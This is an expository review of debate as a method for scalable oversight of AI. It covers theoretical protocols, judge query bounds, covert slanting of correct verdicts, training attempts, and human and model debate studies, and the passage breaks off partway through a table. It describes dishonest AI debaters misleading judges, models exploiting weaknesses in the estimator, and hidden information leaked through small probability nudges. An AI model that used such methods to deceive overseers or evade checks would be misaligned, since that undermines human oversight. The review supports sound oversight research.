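Mathematical proofs are also unstable, because a single bad step invalidates the whole proof. The prover-estimator paper suggests having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the new protocol for everything else. This would work well if every question divided into proofs and noisy evidence, but a long chain of physical reasoning, rewritten so that a layperson can follow each step, may not fit either category.

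### A simpler protocol for the same arguments

Li and colleagues, all of whom also worked on the corrected paper, used the fact that stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists already knew. This led them to a protocol in which Bob does not estimate anything.

Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Bob calculates ρ from her stated answers and the rule for combining them. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with that one, until a person checks the last claim.

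The calculation gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight for all the subclaims that meets this condition is ρ, and Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If 66 of 99 studies are favourable, at least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so each favourable study gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, even though he doesn't know which ones are false.

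After *d* levels, his chance of catching her is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss proves that something was wrong. Repeating the debate 293 times would catch a false answer 99% of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would require checking 970,299 claims.

Honest play is a dominant strategy in this protocol, so it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for every question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average. Bob no longer has to tailor his odds to Alice's habits, and the protocol avoids the ρ²ᵈ growth in his work. Training should be easier because the debaters don't have to keep adjusting to each other.

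Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. To judge an argument with sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels reliably, a protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ human answers. This holds even if the checker sees the entire argument and has an honest Bob to help, as long as the questions at the bottom are all different. A protocol that handles more sensitive arguments would need to use some knowledge of how human judgement works. Chen and colleagues have a method that needs only one query if the black box is a simple kind of polynomial, but there is no particular reason to expect human judgement to be one.

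Bob needs to understand the arithmetic of Alice's argument but doesn't need to know anything about the drug, so for a simple rule like a majority vote, an ordinary program could replace him. The procedure resembles a tax audit more than a debate, and it doesn't rely on the original idea that a capable opponent will expose lies. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob's own ability to solve the problem could help with more sensitive arguments.

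The protocol replaces Bob's estimates with Alice's commitment to an answer for every subclaim, under a combining rule that everyone accepts in advance. Calculating ρ for a majority vote is easy, but it is much harder to say whether a majority vote is the right rule for studies that differ in size and quality. Most questions that people argue about have no agreed rule.

### How much the judge has to read

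The figure of 23 bits for checking a million-step computation comes from *Debate is efficient with your time*, in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a more general result for debaters with unlimited computing power. For every problem that debate can settle in the 2018 theory, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. (Formally the class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the help of a fixed hint for each question length.)

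The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step of the procedure the judge would use to decide it, and Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, which means reading log₂ *m* + 3 bits if the procedure has *m* steps. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 20 queries for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem is. But for a question of that length, a procedure with *n*³ steps, where *n* is the number of bits in the question, would need 63 queries.

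If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, a judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. A judge that chooses at random which bits to read can read at most about three fewer. Even a slightly higher lower bound would be difficult to prove, because showing that a problem in NP needs log₂ *n* + 6 bits would also show that it needs circuits with at least 8*n* gates, and the best known bound of that kind is about 5*n*.

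The paper drops the limit on the debaters' computation and assumes that both debaters fully know the judge's procedure. Nobody has a full description of how a person judges, or a usable one of how a large language model does, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also ask whether the result holds for debaters of limited ability, and whether debates between real language models follow the predicted pattern. A small number of bits does not necessarily mean little work for the judge, since a person might need an hour of background reading to judge one step.

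### Learning what convinces the judge

The protocols described so far assume that AI systems can compute more than their judges. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argued in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a superhuman system's advantage is more likely to come from having learned more about the world than from greater computing power. Physical computers probably cannot solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems efficiently, however intelligent they are. When AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, seems to solve such a problem efficiently, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

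Debaters in training also have to learn what convinces the judge, which earlier theory assumed they already knew. In the model that Lechner and colleagues studied, the debaters know a set of possible judges that includes the real one. Questions arrive one at a time, and the debaters propose an answer, argue about it and see the verdict but never the correct answer.

Trying to win can be a poor goal in this setting. Suppose a question has two possible answers and two possible arguments. The judge reaches the correct answer if Alice uses the sound argument, whatever Bob replies, but agrees with Bob if she uses the unsound one. Bob's worst case is that Alice starts with the correct answer and the sound argument, because he then loses every round. No strategy can improve on that, so if Bob cares only about his worst case, he may as well agree with everything Alice proposes. But one time in four,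 Alice starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. If Bob agrees with her, she wins every round and has no reason to change.

Lechner and colleagues would instead score Bob on regret, which ignores the rounds he could not have won. Under this score, a Bob who always disagrees has no regret, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. But the example depends heavily on the worst-case standard. A Bob trained on actual wins would keep losing by agreeing, so he would presumably try something else. Regret is also awkward to measure in practice, because working out which rounds Bob could have won requires knowing how the judge decides.

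Their other results depend less on this standard for Bob. In one example, debaters who cooperate to find the answer make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters, even with regret as their goal, can be wrong half the time. Mistakes by the judge are especially damaging. For every *d*, there are cases in which learning from a perfect judge takes at most *d* mistakes, but *k* wrong verdicts raise the total to something proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except for *k* wrong ones, the total stays close to *k* when *k* is large.

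This theory replaces the assumption that the debaters know their judge with the assumption that the judge belongs to a known set of candidates that is simple enough to learn from. Nobody can write down such a set for human judges, so *d* has no known value for any real question. The warning about mistaken verdicts still matters, because people judging hard questions will make mistakes.

### A correct verdict with a slant

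Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examined what other beliefs a judge might form during a debate that ends in the right verdict. In their example, a debater argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debate is not about maintenance, so the opponent has no reason to dispute the suggestion. Barnes and Christiano had worried about true claims that lead to a false answer. In this example the answer is right, but the evidence is slanted on a different question.

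Holland and colleagues proved a version of this for doubly-efficient debate with random human answers, where the judge tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities. Alice can reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact by shifting every probability slightly up for "yes" or slightly down for "no". For the least sensitive computations (*K* = 1), shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points barely affect her chance of winning. The information she reveals grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so a computation of several million steps can reveal a substantial part of the fact.

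The proof covers a narrower case than the bridge. It assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99%, and it measures what an observer could work out in principle, which may differ from what a human reader would believe. It also assumes that the observer sees the whole transcript. Holland and colleagues cite *Debate is efficient with your time* among the protocols whose judge inspects only a small part of a computation, and a judge who read only 23 bits could learn at most 23 bits about anything. Holland and colleagues did not analyse prover-estimator debate, where Alice has more freedom because she chooses the subclaims. The prover-estimator paper lists information hidden in subclaims as an unsolved problem.

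As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last *W* steps. This catches consistent nudges that are smaller by a factor of about √*W*, but requires the judge to do more checking. However, a debater who alternated upward and downward nudges in a pattern known to the reader would have an average error close to zero.

Holland and colleagues thus drop the assumption that a correct verdict makes the whole exchange safe. Their remedy requires a neutral baseline to compare Alice's reports with. For a probability, the judge can get one by asking enough people the same question, but nobody has a baseline for which facts about a damaged bridge a neutral debater would mention.

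### First attempts to run the protocols

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in a version of prover-estimator debate, in what appears to be the only published attempt. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They debated whether a given answer was correct, using questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the debaters for up to 100 rounds, updating Bob in every round and Alice in every fifth, roughly as the theory recommends.

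The debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou concluded that a game can have a good equilibrium that training does not find, and argued that the models' small size was not the only cause of the failures.

Their conclusion identifies a gap, because the theorem proves that a good Bob exists without showing how to train one. However, the experiment is a weak test of the protocol. Guan and Hou trained Bob to match the larger models' verdicts on the subclaims, whereas the protocol gives him a verdict only on the last claim. To represent stability, they took a majority of several votes at the final step, which makes the judge more consistent but doesn't change how strongly a conclusion depends on its subclaims. In the runs without training, the estimator sometimes failed to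 give a valid probability, so it is hard to put the blame mainly on the incentives.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes the second debater. It saves the state of a single AI system and restores that state before each question, so that the system's answer cannot depend on the judge's other questions. The OpenAI team's cross-examination used saved copies for the same purpose. The rewinding method does not assume that any system is truthful, but it requires robust computations, and a system with access to outside storage could defeat it. It also uses no cryptography. Guan and colleagues considered this an advantage because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions, which advances in AI are now testing.

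Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations that consult a digit classifier like the judge in the 2018 experiment. The largest computation would normally consult it 67 million times, but the checker needed a median of about 76 consultations across all sizes. The checker also had other work to do, so it was faster than direct calculation only for computations with more than about seven million consultations. For the largest, it took an eighth of the time. They had built these computations to be robust, so the test doesn't measure how often ordinary arguments are robust. No published experiment appears to have measured ρ for arguments about real questions.

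## Reading-comprehension debates with human debaters and judges

The physics debates at OpenAI produced no figures on how often judges chose correctly under the final rules. A group at New York University (NYU) collected such figures in three later studies, in which people debated questions about short stories. The two 2022 studies found that debate did not help the judges, but the 2023 study found that it did, after the group changed almost every part of the design.

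### A story the judge has not read

The questions came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test for language models. It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of 1,500 to 6,000 words, mostly old science fiction stories. For each question, five people had about 45 seconds each to search the text for an answer. The half of the questions that most of the five got wrong became the hard set. When three careful readers answered without a time limit, their majority choice was correct on 89% of the hard questions.

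For a debate, the researchers keep the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and assign one to each side. The debaters have read the story, but the judge has not or sees it only briefly. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed hiding the text from the judge as a substitute for using debaters who reason better than the judge. With this setup, the researchers know the correct answer, the judge can rarely guess it, and a debater becomes an expert on the story in about half an hour.

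Using stories also limits what the debates can test. Many of the questions depend on a small part of the text. According to *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long texts, extracted paragraphs are enough to answer most of them. An honest debater can search the whole story for the passage that exposes a lie, so the design hardly tests obfuscated arguments. The debates also can't run for very long. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the NYU work, Bowman (2023) observed that the debaters would eventually quote the entire story, and the judge could then ignore them and read it.

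### Two null results

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument could run to 500 characters, with up to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus for every judge who chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for wrong answers because they are harder to defend.

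The judges were 194 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds with the full story, shown alone, with the writers' quotations highlighted, or with both the quotations and the arguments. Three workers judged each question in each condition, giving about 13,000 judgements for the 1,472 questions in the published dataset.

The quotations improved judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that both hurried and careful readers had found tempting. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

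One possible reason is that the judges barely read the arguments. Their median time was 57 seconds with arguments and 54 without. Two full-length arguments total roughly 170 words, too many to read in three extra seconds, so the judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, nearly a quarter said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. Parrish and colleagues doubted that the time limit was the cause, because limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds had made little difference in a pilot. They suspected that the arguments were unhelpful because the two writers had worked independently, so neither pointed out flaws in the other's case.

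They tested this suspicion a few months later in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Professional writers added a counter-argument to each existing argument. The researchers also chose better judges, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers from a pilot, and gave them five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain, and the payments made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure at first, and later for anyone less than 75% sure.

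| What the judges saw | Abstain below | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and quotations | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Story, quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments had a significant effect on accuracy. Poor writing does not seem to explain this. In a sample the researchers rated, every type of argument averaged above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they attacked. Parrish and colleagues suspected that questions of interpretation, such as those about a story's mood, were partly responsible, because both answers to them are somewhat defensible. They thought debate might still help with highly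 technical tasks.

Even with two turns, this was only a limited form of debate. The first writers had finished before the second ones started, so nobody had to defend a claim after an opponent attacked it.

### Live debates with a judge who asks questions

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. The researchers used only hard questions whose answers all the careful readers had agreed on, and excluded any that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of the story.

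The judge never saw the story. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, and then the judge and the debaters took turns until the judge ended the debate. A debater had 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater who lied about the story still couldn't pass off an invented quotation as real. After each round the judge could ask questions and had to state a probability for each answer.

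The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. A debater's score depended on the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. Everyone received hourly pay regardless of score and competed only for places on a leaderboard.

Michael and colleagues selected one debate as a good example. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold weapons to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov saying that his side favoured any disturbance near the United States. The judge, who had leaned towards the wrong answer after the opening statements, asked the honest debater how Pashkov had framed the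 Cubans. In reply, the honest debater quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge finished 99% sure of the correct answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the judge did not reach the correct answer.

According to Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), this was the first debate study to use consultancy as its baseline. In consultancy, the adviser has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer and gets twice as much space per turn as a debater. Refusing to answer does not help the adviser, because the judge knows which answer the adviser is defending and would take silence as a bad sign. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers and may reward one that only sounds right. Other studies soon adopted it, including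 *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

The team also ran both formats with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, in place of the human debaters. The judges were always people.

| Debaters | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
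| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancy, so seeing more of the text does not explain the judges' higher accuracy.

The ten-point gap is only marginally statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 79% to 90% for debate and 65% to 83% for consultancy, and the interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 points. The reported p-value is 0.04, or just under 0.05 after allowing for differences between judges. The team introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, when participants were used to debates but not to consultancy. This inexperience may have made judges less accurate,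 but it may also have made dishonest consultants less effective, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

Judges also had a better sense of their own reliability after debates. Their final confidence differed from their accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 17 after consultancy. But when they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time. Michael and colleagues thought that further training and simple rules, such as not stopping after one round, could prevent many of the mistakes. The two best judges, both co-authors of the study, made no errors in 36 debates. Bowman, another co-author, was less optimistic. He noted that after months of practice judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions, and he saw no easy way to make the method really robust.

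### Why GPT-4 made no difference to the judges

GPT-4 debated poorly. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates, and judges rated it much lower for engaging with its opponent. It was also unconvincing as a consultant defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended the correct answer. Human consultants defending wrong answers misled the judge 40% of the time.

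Michael and colleagues concluded that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets more accurate and consultancy less so. This would matter because oversight has to keep working as AI systems improve. But they compared only two levels of skill, human and GPT-4, and the GPT-4 results don't differ significantly from the human ones in either debate or consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 12 points larger with people than with GPT-4, with a margin of error of about 16 points. GPT-4 had also been trained to be helpful and honest, which may have made it worse at lying for reasons that have little to do with skill.

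### Explaining the change from null to positive

| | Single-turn (2022) | Two-turn (2022) | Live debate (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's view of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | Debaters' quotations only |
| Exchange | One argument each | Arguments and counter-arguments | Until the judge stops |
| Judge's questions | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters and researchers |
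| Debaters' incentive | Cash per judge persuaded | Cash per judge persuaded | Leaderboard score |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The 19 participants |
| Quotations | Up to three per argument | The same, plus optional new ones | Up to 250 characters per turn |
| Comparison | Same material without arguments | Same material without arguments | Consultancy |

Michael and colleagues stress three of these differences. Debaters who may always face another round have more reason to avoid claims they cannot defend. Judges who can ask questions get answers about what confuses them. Judges who cannot skim the story have to rely on the debaters. All three explanations are plausible, but the studies cannot separate them because the group changed everything at once.

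The evidence on individual features is weaker. Adding a second turn made no difference in the 2022 study, where 72.8% of judgements were correct after the arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found no difference between one and two turns, though it used language models as both debaters and judges. Two turns may still be too few for the threat of another reply to matter. In pilots for the 2023 study, debates without questions from the judge were more confusing and often ended too early, but the team did not report accuracy for them. The closest thing to a controlled comparison came from replacing human debaters with GPT-4, after which debate lost its advantage. That suggests the debaters' skill matters, but it doesn't show that the 2022 design would have worked with student debaters.

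The results may not conflict, because the studies used different baselines. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the best quotations. The 2023 study tested whether an opponent helps a judge who would otherwise hear from one possibly dishonest adviser. It had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so some of debate's advantage could come from the quotations alone. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, similarly consider consultancy a weak baseline, because beating it amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

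### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

For these people and these stories, lying was probably harder than refuting a lie. Human liars fooled the judge 40% of the time as consultants but only 16% of the time in debate, where an opponent who had read the story could answer them. This is the most direct evidence from the three studies for the central claim of "AI safety via debate" (2018).

Michael and colleagues' result is not evidence about debaters who have trained intensively to win. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence, which the researchers took as a sign that more skilled debaters would do better. But dishonest debaters would also improve with skill, and their missed opportunities are harder to spot. Anyone can check the story for a decisive passage that the honest debater overlooked, but finding a lie that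 would have worked requires inventing it and guessing how the judge would have reacted. The researchers acknowledged that there might be strong dishonest strategies their debaters had not discovered.

Judges also started with almost no false beliefs about the stories. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so the study did not test whether debate can overcome a false belief. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) later tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using human judges, AI debaters and scientific topics about which roughly half the judges started with a false belief. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it.

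The 2023 rules also treated lies less strictly than the original proposal. Judges did not have to vote against a debater caught lying, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. Judges usually voted against the debater anyway when the lie was obvious, but at least one debater arguing for the correct answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

Debaters in the original game choose which answer to defend, but here the researchers assigned the sides. The study therefore tests whether an honest debater can beat a liar, not whether a debater would choose to be honest. If the correct answer wins 84% of the time, a debater who must use the same policy on every question does better by telling the truth, but one who could recognise the other 16% in advance would do better to lie on those questions.

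## Language models debating without being trained for it

In the 2023 reading-comprehension study, debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Three months later, Akbir Khan and colleagues found the advantage again with a newer version of GPT-4, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They instructed the model to defend an assigned answer and persuade the judge, without training it to debate. Several other teams have since done the same. Such experiments can show whether hearing a debate helps a judge, but not whether models trained on the judge's verdicts would learn to be honest.

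### Debates about hidden stories

Khan and colleagues took hard questions from QuALITY and hid the stories from the judges. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, in turns of up to 150 words, and software marked which of their quotations came from the story. Consultants had 300 words per turn, so judges read about the same amount in both formats. Both debaters and consultants submitted the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

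The 21 human judges chose the correct answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. Human judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, the same gap as in the 2023 study with human debaters.

Michael and colleagues had suggested that their debates worked partly because judges could ask questions and debaters might always face another round. The new results count against both explanations. Khan and colleagues let some human judges question the debaters and gave others a finished transcript, and the two groups were equally accurate. Model judges' accuracy peaked after one or two rounds, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did clearly worse in longer debates.

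The quotations mattered much more than the arguments. GPT-4-Turbo judged least accurately when it saw only arguments and most accurately when it saw only quotations. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy, because the arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Debate's advantage in 2023 may likewise have come largely from two debaters competing to find the best evidence. When human judges went wrong in the 2024 debates, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

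Human judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. In debates without questions from the judge, discarding every verdict given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the debated questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Model judges were overconfident and favoured longer arguments. They sometimes changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified.

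### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

Khan and colleagues tested Michael and colleagues' conclusion that skill makes debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. They built 20 debaters from four language models, ran a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and gave each debater an Elo rating. On this scale, borrowed from chess, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten games for every one lost.

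Models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When two copies of the same debater argued about new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debater had a high rating. But as consultants became more persuasive, those defending wrong answers improved most, and judges became less accurate.

This is better evidence than the 2023 comparison, and developers could use a rating based only on wins even for questions whose answers they do not know. But the ratings depended mainly on which language model a debater used, and the stronger models also quoted more genuine passages and invented fewer. Debaters here may have persuaded largely by finding the right passage, which favours the truth when software exposes fake quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without such a check a dishonest debater could make up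 a different story. As with GPT-4 in 2023, training for honesty may also have made the models worse at arguing for false answers, since debaters assigned those answers often conceded.

### Nine sets of questions, most with nothing hidden

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate helps when the judge is less capable, rather than less informed, than the debaters. They used nine sets of questions. In three, only the debaters could see the article. These included QuALITY and a set of graduate-level science questions whose "article" was an expert's explanation of the answer. In the other six, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Five of these covered subjects such as arithmetic, logic and common misconceptions, and the sixth combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters,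 and the judge was either the same model or a weaker one.

The design compares debate with three baselines. The first is a judge who gets no help and cannot see the article. This judge is often close to guessing, so debate may do better only because it passes on some of the article. The second is a judge with one adviser, who also provides information but defends the wrong answer half the time. The third is a judge who answers alone with all the material. This baseline is the hardest to beat, because the debaters have nothing to reveal and can help only by reasoning or checking better than the judge.

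Debate beat consultancy on every type of question. The comparison with a judge answering alone was much less favourable:

| Judge | Debate against no help, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the debaters | Better | Worse |

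The right-hand column covers the five text-only sets. The gain for GPT-3.5 has a p-value of 0.037, which is weak evidence when a study makes this many comparisons. On tasks that included an article, every judge did best by reading it and ignoring the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly despite having the same information as the debaters. In 11 of the 12 on logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. Half of the 12 on common misconceptions depended on an ambiguous question. The judge was more often the weak point in these debates, whereas the honest debater had been in debates about stories the judge couldn't read. Failures by the judge count more against the hope that a weak judge only has to follow one contested line of argument.

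More persuasive debaters again made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller than in the earlier study and almost vanished when the judge had all the material. Extra rounds made no significant difference, and asking judges to reason step by step before deciding tended to make them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the models had little practice at judging debates, because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly.

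### Letting an adviser choose its side

In practice, people wouldn't tell an AI adviser to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore reanalysed their transcripts, keeping those in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. For debate, they kept those in which one of the two debaters defended the answer it would have chosen and its opponent defended the other. The model's own choice was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

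Judges mostly agreed with a consultant of this kind, whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also some of the right ones. When the articles were hidden from them, judges were even more accurate with consultancy than with debate.

A made-up example shows how the better form of oversight can be less accurate. Suppose an adviser answers 88 out of 100 questions correctly. A judge who always agrees with the adviser is right 88 times but catches none of the 12 errors. If an opponent persuades a second judge to reject six of the errors and nine of the correct answers, that judge is right only 85 times. But if developers train the adviser on these verdicts, only the second judge's verdicts would penalize any of its mistakes.

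Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues made this objection the basis of their 2025 benchmark. They argued that if accuracy were the goal, researchers could let a model pick its own answer and tell the judge to believe it. A Claude model from 2024 picked the correct answer to school maths problems more than 90% of the time, so this would look like excellent oversight while providing none. They proposed to measure what the adviser gains by telling the truth:

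log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer when the adviser argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer when the adviser argues for that. If *p*(true) is 0.8 and *p*(false) is 0.6, honesty has an advantage of about 0.29, and if the judge believes every adviser, it has no advantage.

The experiment used 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as advisers, some of which had a calculator. The reported scores use squared errors instead of logarithms, on a scale from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. For the judge alone and for debates with simultaneous turns, the score converts directly into the average probability given to the correct answer. That probability was about 81% for the judge alone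 and about 85% after debate, so most of debate's lead over consultancy came from consultancy scoring far below the judge alone.

A single one-sided argument that the judge could not reply to scored 1.23. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. That may be right, but the two kinds of adviser also had different instructions, and consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. The measure also relies on current models being able to lie well on request, and how often they conceded in the story debates suggests that they may not be able to.

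### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject judges may already have strong feelings about, which is rarely true of a science fiction story they haven't read. The study used 121 factual claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. It recruited 68 people in the United States as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each judge marked a claim true or false, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The debaters and consultants could cite relevant sources.

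Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell slightly over 448 consultancies, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Their confidence was also more realistic after debate. Their Brier score, an average squared error for which lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, compared with 0.25 for someone who always said 50%.

The paper's abstract gives an improvement of 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream views, which is easy to misread. It is the gap between debate and consultancy after the session. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups:

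| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate's lead over consultancy was so large among mainstream judges because consultancy harmed their accuracy. When they started with the correct answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept it only 39.5% of the time. Sceptical judges kept it 60.9% of the time, and debate's 4.7-point advantage among them was not statistically significant. For mainstream judges, then, having an opposing debater mattered at least as much for protecting correct beliefs as for correcting false ones. The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so "sceptical" describes a general outlook rather than a tendency to be wrong about these claims.

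For their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues wrote claims about ten little-known technologies so that a false general belief would make a false specific claim plausible. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides with no private source to quote, and each participant judged only one claim.

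The debate group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while the consultancy group's fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. These percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people. With groups that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than random guessing, and the nine-point gap between the groups afterwards could be chance. The debate group's lower starting point may also explain part of its larger gain. The study is decent evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but much weaker evidence that it made them reliable judges.

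One of the remedies for bias suggested in 2018 was to pool several people's verdicts. Doing this, with more weight given to confident verdicts, brought accuracy after debate to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the case with each other afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

### When the judge is a weaker model

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to eight language models. In most cases debate did not help:

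| Model judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
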